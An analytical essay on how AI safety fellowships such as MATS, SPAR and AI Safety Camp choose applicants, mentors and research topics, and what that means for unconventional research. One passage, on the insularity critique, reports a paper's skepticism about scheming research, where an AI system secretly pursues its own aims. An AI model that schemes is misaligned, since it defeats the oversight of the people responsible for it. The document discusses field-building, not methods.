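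MATS's admissions reward some of the same familiarity. Applicants ordered a list of AI risks by priority and scored higher the closer they came to a reference ordering. According to MATS, streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. A high score may reflect good judgment about the risks, but someone who has taken an introductory course will also have a better idea of the expected answer.

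This may have less to do with prejudice than with which résumés employers know how to interpret. The experienced manager who told Clay he would hire a former MATS fellow over an outside manager added that employers understand what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. He thought two or three of four people he had hired might have been passed over if the person reading their résumés had not recognized what was special about them. Employers could reduce the problem by learning to interpret more kinds of résumé while still using the fellowship as a signal.

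The unpaid middle step is harder to defend. Stipends let people join a fellowship without savings, but if applicants need to do a SPAR project first to have a realistic chance, that unpaid work restores part of the barrier that stipends removed. Many people can fit ten hours a week around a job, but this is much harder for those who also have children to look after.

Credentials can also become a goal in themselves. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes about seven months spent mainly applying for jobs and fellowships, which its author concluded meant practicing "signaling competence rather than actually being competent". The post recommends offering specific, free help to people whose work seems important. One commenter had handed a whole organization over to a volunteer who had helped out competently for a while. Such help is still a signal, and the kind hiring managers trust most,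 because they have seen the work themselves. But this approach works best for people who can afford to work for nothing, as the author acknowledges and several readers stressed.

A related worry is that prestige changes who applies. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a critic argues that a program's incentives point toward the best-paid and most prestigious jobs, which are in machine learning at AI companies. A defender of MATS replied by comparing it with SPAR, which is less prestigious and had accepted about 300 people, roughly three times as many as MATS. The defender would bet that SPAR's participants have much less research impact on average, but acknowledged that there could be other reasons for the difference. SPAR's part-time, remote and unpaid format is certainly one. The comparison would also show only that MATS's fellows are productive, while the critic's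 concern is whether they care about safety.

Employers see the fellowships on a résumé but not the rejections. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate with some research experience in robustness and security asks whether a year of rejections means something is wrong with their background or their approach. One reply came from someone who advises major technology organizations on AI safety and whose work politicians had cited in parliament twice in the previous year. For at least five years, every AI safety fellowship this person applied to had rejected them, most recently a week earlier.

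## Which research the programs favor

Fellows at MATS usually get their topics from their mentors. MATS picks the mentors first and then admits fellows who suit them, so it settles most of what a cohort will study before anyone applies. Rocket and colleagues justified this order mainly by saying that mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. A newcomer with an unusual idea can therefore pursue it at MATS only if a mentor shares it or agrees to supervise it.

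### How MATS chose mentors in 2023

For winter 2023-24, the MATS executives reviewed everyone who had offered to mentor. They asked how much each person's research was likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and how much research and mentoring the person had done. They also considered the research's "exploration value", which included the chance that an agenda could change the field's paradigm if the field needed that. They weighed what the person would do without MATS and how supporting them would shape the wider field. For example, a mentor who already got good students through a university gained less from the program.

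MATS wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets", because some agendas will fail. As Rocket and colleagues pointed out, the value of one mentor then depends on the others. A new mentor adds less expected benefit when the program already has mentors with the same idea. Suppose one agenda has a 10% chance of solving an important problem, and a second mentor working on it would raise that to 12%. A mentor with an independent agenda that has only a 5% chance would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 14.5% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95), so the less promising agenda adds more than twice as much. This is a good argument for supporting heterodox work, which rejects or bypasses the assumptions of the field's dominant agendas, even if the heterodox researcher is probably wrong.

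MATS also described its approach as greedy, meaning that it focused on the next cohort rather than later ones. Greedy strategies tend to explore too little because what people learn from exploring is mostly useful later. Including exploration value among the criteria partly corrects for this, but Rocket and colleagues did not give it a weight.

The executives also worried about their own influence. One cohort of about 60 scholars equaled about 12% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers, so too many mentors of one kind could unintentionally change the field's composition. That winter's 23 mentors represented ten agendas, including cooperative AI, provable safety and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable. Even so, 52% of the presentations at the end of the program were on interpretability, because some mentors take many more scholars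 than others. Neel Nanda's interpretability stream alone had ten of the 63 scholars.

Rocket and colleagues said they would reduce the large share of interpretability work, support mentors in AI governance, and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors.

### Ratings from twelve advisors

By the time the advisors started work, MATS had many more would-be mentors than it could support. Ryan Kidd wrote in 2023 that it had turned down only about two prospective mentors that summer. For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they wanted 223 scholars, but MATS expected to admit 80. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor. Researchers with unusual agendas, who had once needed to do little more than volunteer, now had to compete for a place.

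MATS recruited 12 advisors from nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. They rated mentor applicants from 1 to 10, recommended how many scholars each should have, and stated their confidence and any conflicts of interest. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and took some between 5 and 7 to diversify the research, partly to counter possible biases among the advisors. It chose these cutoffs partly to fill the planned 80 places. MATS called this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors, mentors pick scholars, and scholars often pick the projects.

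Averaging ratings favors applicants whom everyone likes moderately. Someone with four ratings of 7 would normally be accepted. Someone with ratings of 10, 9, 4 and 3 averages 6.5 and would depend on MATS's discretion, while ratings of 10, 4, 3 and 2 average 4.75, below the lower cutoff. Yet a portfolio of bets is supposed to include agendas that one expert finds outstanding and the rest dismiss. MATS reduced this problem by considering raters' confidence and paying special attention to specialists in neglected areas, but it had few such specialists to consult. Only one of the 12 advisors worked on agent foundations, and almost every applicant had at least three raters, so most of the people rating an agent-foundations researcher would have worked on something else.

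MATS first kept its advisors' names private so that the advisors could be honest, as academic journals do with reviewers. A reader replied that aggregate figures about the advisors did not give outsiders enough information to judge whether to trust the process. MATS later named ten of the 12. At least three of them, Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, had been MATS mentors, and Marius Hobbhahn was an alumnus. MATS did not count advisors' ratings of themselves, but people it had already selected helped select the next group. For summer 2025, it added five more advisors, including Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who had both been mentors in winter 2023-24 and are known for work on cooperation between AI systems.

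### What the cohorts worked on

The table shows the outcome of the winter 2024-25 selection, with acceptance rates calculated from MATS's counts. The "agency" track covered how ideal agents would reason, how agents interact, and how some can be aligned with others. It included agent foundations and cooperative AI, so it is the closest of the five to theoretical alignment work.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
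|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 (31%) |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 (22%) |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 (23%) |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 (10%) |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 (13%) |

MATS sharply cut its share of interpretability research, from 52% of presentations to 23% of scholars in a year. These are different measures, but the drop is too large for that difference to explain. Half of the advisors worked on some kind of interpretability, yet interpretability applicants had the lowest acceptance rate, so the advisors evidently did not just vote for their own field.

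Oversight, control and evaluations together had 53% of scholars. These subjects are largely experimental and close to what AI companies need, so the cohort was less concentrated than the previous one but not necessarily more heterodox. If MATS had given the agency track the same acceptance rate and number of scholars per mentor as oversight and control, the track would have had about 20 scholars instead of ten. The gap could reflect the advisors' taste or the strength of the applicants, and mentors also decided how many scholars they wanted.

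By summer 2026, MATS had a separate theory track. About three-quarters of applicants were considered for the empirical track, though people could apply to more than one. The biosecurity and founding tracks that MATS added in autumn broaden the program, but neither gives more room to unusual ideas about alignment. The interdisciplinary PIBBSS fellowship remains small, and its planned 2026-27 cohort is about a fifth the size of MATS's summer intake.

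### Why unusual work may lose out

A fellow with 12 weeks might choose between an experiment with an 80% chance of a modest paper and a theoretical question with a 10% chance of an important result after a year. By the end of the program, work on the theoretical question will almost certainly have produced nothing an employer can read. Mentors who want usable results have the same reason to offer the experiment, so both may favor it even if neither thinks it matters more.

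Some programs build this preference into their format. LASR Labs, which gives every team 13 weeks to submit a paper, calls itself "built for research output". This format suits work with a known method much better than exploratory work, where the first months often go into working out the question.

MATS addresses the lack of time with its extension, which gives many fellows about a year. In 2023-24, however, grades on research plans helped decide who could stay, so fellows had to commit to a direction early to get more time. This is probably less of an obstacle now that most fellows continue.

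Sponsors also state preferences. OpenAI said it particularly wanted work that was "empirically grounded, technically strong" and useful to researchers in general. A test of how often AI agents break their instructions easily meets all three criteria. A proof about idealized agents may be technically strong, but it is not empirical, and few people outside its subfield would read it. OpenAI did not exclude such work, and it listed ethics among its priorities and welcomed social scientists, but applicants read these descriptions to learn what will get them accepted.

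The company programs include some unorthodox topics. According to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*, the safety track covers AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could have interests that people should protect. The conceptual reasoning fellowship takes in problems that have no single checkable answer, but Business Today reports that its fellows will spend their time designing evaluations and training environments for Claude, so the company has already decided how to use their philosophical skill.

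Kidd wrote in 2023 that philanthropic funders' priorities, which MATS largely endorsed, also partly determined its choice of mentors, and that MATS was looking for other funders so that it could support more speculative work. Remmelt Ellen, who coordinates AI Safety Camp, wrote in the appeal for its tenth edition that he had heard another organization had to choose research topics that Open Philanthropy's staff liked in order to get funding from Open Philanthropy. This is weak evidence, because Ellen did not name the organization and had publicly criticized Open Philanthropy. Kidd's statement is better evidence, though for a milder claim, because he was describing his own program and had no reason to exaggerate.

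### The insularity critique

Critics in universities object instead to the field's insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* criticizes AI safety researchers for building their own system for training, funding and publishing, largely outside universities. MATS and ARENA get much of their money from a small circle of donors connected to effective altruism, and many of the people involved live and work close together in London and the Bay Area. The article argues that, as a result, ideas get too little scrutiny and research gathers in a few clusters.

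The main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the exact computations inside a neural network. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and attributed the surge to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that trainees did not engage with mainstream academic venues and therefore reinvented existing methods. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that students needed advisors and funders needed people to fund, so academics had good reasons to take up the subject whatever its merits.

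Transformer also describes a paper on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The paper compares this research with studies of ape language fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. It notes that most of the papers claiming to find scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of people who already expected very powerful AI soon. The comparison does not show that any particular result is wrong, but it suggests that skeptics should help design the experiments. That rarely happens if a program trains fellows only under people who share its concerns.

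The usual defense of insularity is that it saves time. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that taking on people he already knew was much easier than vetting strangers. The criticism is more credible because the article describes the influence of Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving.

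The academic critics and the defenders of unconventional work would want different remedies. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, found that safety researchers outside universities gave three reasons for not publishing in mainstream machine-learning venues: the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. A fellowship that teaches beginners to write conference papers addresses the second reason and so makes the field less insular. But requiring such papers makes it harder to justify projects that reviewers would not recognize. Professionalization can therefore open AI safety to outside criticism while narrowing the research that newcomers attempt.

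By winter 2024-25, MATS had reduced the share of its program devoted to interpretability, about a year before Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. This is some evidence that the programs can correct for fashions in research, though MATS arguably helped create this one.

### AI Safety Camp as the alternative

AI Safety Camp does not need established mentors, because its project leads bring their own ideas. Each organizer can accept projects without the others' approval. In the discussion of the camp's early 2024 fundraising appeal, Linsefors described her own policy as a "lets try everything" approach. She asked for a reasonable plan, an explanation of how the project might reduce risk under assumptions that were at least consistent, and no large danger of harm. She thought there was a significant chance that nobody had yet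 thought of the solution to alignment, and that the way to find it was to "let people follow their own ideas, and avoid top down curation".

The ninth edition, then running, had 26 projects, ranging from agent foundations to copyright litigation. In 2026, Groundless Alignment offered three tracks through the camp. One explored the claim that AI will keep struggling to have integrity, and another designed infrastructure for a time when AI is cheap and fast but only moderately intelligent. Neither seems like a typical company fellowship project.

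AI Safety Camp is cheap to run. It said that $40,000 would pay for its 11th edition with 25 projects, or $1,600 a project. Stipends and compute for two MATS fellows came to as much as $54,000 in summer 2026.

Even these sums have been hard to raise. AI Safety Camp had received grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and after FTX collapsed, the camp set aside $255,000 in case it had to return the money. It froze a year's salary for three staff, and two organizers ran the ninth edition as volunteers, warning that it might be the last. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen asked for at least $20,000 for the edition after the 2026 camp and said the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match every donation. With 41 days left, the appeal had raised nothing on that site. The page also quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing".

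#### The case against funding it

A skeptic in the 2024 discussion thought there was a better than 30% chance that funders had good reasons to refuse. MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp could no longer expect to attract the best applicants. All but two of the papers the camp listed as its output dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop, though the previous edition alone had 52 participants. The skeptic also doubted Ellen's judgment of research, because he had promoted an argument that advanced AI can never be made safe, and the forum had received it badly. This worry was more serious because many of the camp's projects were philosophical and had no experiments to expose a mistake.

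The skeptic also objected to judging programs by how many new researchers they bring in. If a few people produce most of the valuable research, a program that brings in many average researchers may matter less than one that brings in a single exceptional researcher. MATS selects strictly for the same reason.

Politics may have played a smaller part in the decision not to fund the camp than some supporters suspected. The head of Open Philanthropy's team for this area, who had evaluated the camp, said its leaders' involvement in protests against AI development was not a factor.

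Linsefors replied that the camp was not trying to be MATS. MATS has to make the most of a small pool of well-known mentors, so it cannot grow to take everyone worth training. She argued that programs like MATS are the only ones worth running only if top talent is all that matters and MATS never rejects any of it. She was unsure about the first condition and thought the second "kind of insane". Some camp participants later attend MATS, which supports her argument. She also said that the camp's list of papers left out what alumni wrote afterward, and gave Hobbhahn as an example. The donor who had given €5,000 to keep the camp going worked at Apollo Research and said that about four of the six people on its interpretability team had been to a camp.

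Hobbhahn, who went through the camp and MATS and then advised MATS on its mentors, illustrates Linsefors's case well. But Apollo's interpretability team does mainstream work, so these careers are better evidence that the camp finds talented people than that its unusual projects succeed. The AI Standards Lab, which began as a camp project, comes closer to showing that such projects succeed. Ariel Gil, who works there, thought the European standards it contributed to would have been a lot weaker without its work.

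#### What the outside assessment found

Arb Research also checked the publications of the 101 participants whose careers it had looked up, excluding camp projects and follow-on work from them. It found that 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before. Eight of these, or 7.9% of the 101, had no earlier research experience in AI or related fields and so had plausibly changed course because of the camp. From this, Arb estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

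Dividing the camp's proposed budgets by these rates gave a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, with extremes of $6,000 and $60,000. There were only eight cases, so sampling error alone would allow a true rate of about 4% to 15%. Arb also surveyed participants from all editions, and four of the 24 who answered said the camp had been pivotal. If the camp influenced none of those who didn't answer, the rate would be 1.6%, and the same budgets would give a cost of $38,000 to almost $190,000 per new researcher.

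The assessors were not fully independent. The camp paid for the study, one of the study's authors had taken part in early camps, and a co-founder of Arb was among the alumni who called the camp pivotal. He recused himself and gave the evaluation to someone with no connections to the camp.

Arb did not assess the quality of the work, which is the more important limit for the question of research variety. Like the fellowships, it counted publications, so it could not credit the camp for a promising idea that nobody had yet turned into a paper. The assessment supports the camp as a cheap way into the field, but nobody has shown whether "lets try everything" finds better research directions than a panel of advisors.

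### The 2023 argument about growth

In 2023, several critics objected that programs to build the AI safety movement were growing the field too fast. They worried that there would be more aspiring researchers than jobs, that trainees would end up making AI more powerful, and that naive or deferential newcomers would lower the quality of thinking in the field. MATS called these concerns real and important and answered each one.

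MATS said that three alumni had already started teams or organizations that hired others, including Apollo Research and a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It also said that it offered a four-month extension partly because two months were sometimes too short to recognize a promising researcher.

MATS addressed the risk of speeding up AI by arguing that most of its scholars would have worked in machine learning anyway. It guessed that one more typical scholar working on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers. Even if a cohort produced five capabilities researchers, which MATS thought very unlikely, the harm would cancel the work of at most one scholar in about sixty. This estimate assumes typical researchers, and an alumnus who makes an important advance at a leading company could do far more damage than that.

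MATS had also kept some barriers on purpose. It paid much less than an industry internship, and its application required people to engage seriously with questions about AI safety. Both barriers are lower now that MATS has raised its stipend again and shortened the first application.

The worry that fellows will defer to their mentors bears most directly on which research gets done. MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn their mentors' way of thinking without adopting it uncritically. Besides requiring research plans, it invited speakers with opposing views and housed people from different streams together. Several scholars changed mentors when their interests diverged. These measures are sensible, but they mostly help fellows keep their own opinions. A fellow who disagrees with a mentor may still need that mentor's approval for a project and, later, a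 reference.

This dispute stems from a disagreement about how soon advanced AI will arrive. MATS said it had tried since summer 2022 to "parallelize the field" as much as was prudent, which means having many people work on different problems at once. It acknowledged that slower, more sequential research would make more sense if advanced AI were further away. People who expect it within a few years will give little weight to theory that needs a decade, but those who expect current methods to fail will still want a few people looking for different ones, however soon it arrives.

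### Less work, a smaller share or a higher price

People who say that professionalization has squeezed out unusual research could be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that there is less of it, that it makes up a smaller share of the field, or that researchers give up more by choosing it.

The number of places where a beginner can try unconventional research has probably grown. The first AI Safety Camp had 21 participants in 2018 and the fourth had 32 besides the project leads, compared with 130 in the ninth. Many camp projects are conventional, so these numbers overstate the growth, and they don't show what participants went on to do. In winter 2024-25, MATS paid ten scholars to work on agency, and PIBBSS has continued. Work on one of the earlier unconventional ideas also continues. Jesse Hoogland, a MATS alumnus who became a mentor, now works at Timaeus,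 which applies an uncommon branch of mathematics to how neural networks learn.

Theory's share of research has probably fallen across the paid programs, mainly because conventional research grew faster. MATS's agency track had 13% of scholars in winter 2024-25. If a company added a fellowship as large as MATS with nobody in that area, the combined share would be 6.5%, even if nobody had stopped doing theory. Anthropic alone has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, most of them doing experimental work. The evidence within MATS is more mixed, since interpretability first dominated and then shrank, and the track names have changed too often to follow theory from year to year.

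The best-supported claim is that choosing an unusual topic now costs a beginner more, at least in lost income. MATS pays the same stipend on every track, so a theorist there earns as much as an experimenter. But a fellow who could also get into Anthropic's program gives up about $27,000 over 12 weeks by choosing MATS in 2027, before counting MATS's free housing and meals. AI Safety Camp participants usually work unpaid. Before 2023, almost every way into the field paid little, so the loss was much smaller. It has grown because conventional programs became so well paid, even though support for theory also improved.

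There is less direct evidence that working on theory hurts careers. Employers value papers and endorsements from people they know, and MATS's relevance multiplier favors applicants whose experience matches an available stream, so a theorist with no published result probably has fewer options. MATS could check this by comparing how often fellows from each track get extensions, publish, and find jobs in the field within 18 months. It could also ask fellows whether they would have chosen a different topic if every program had paid the same.
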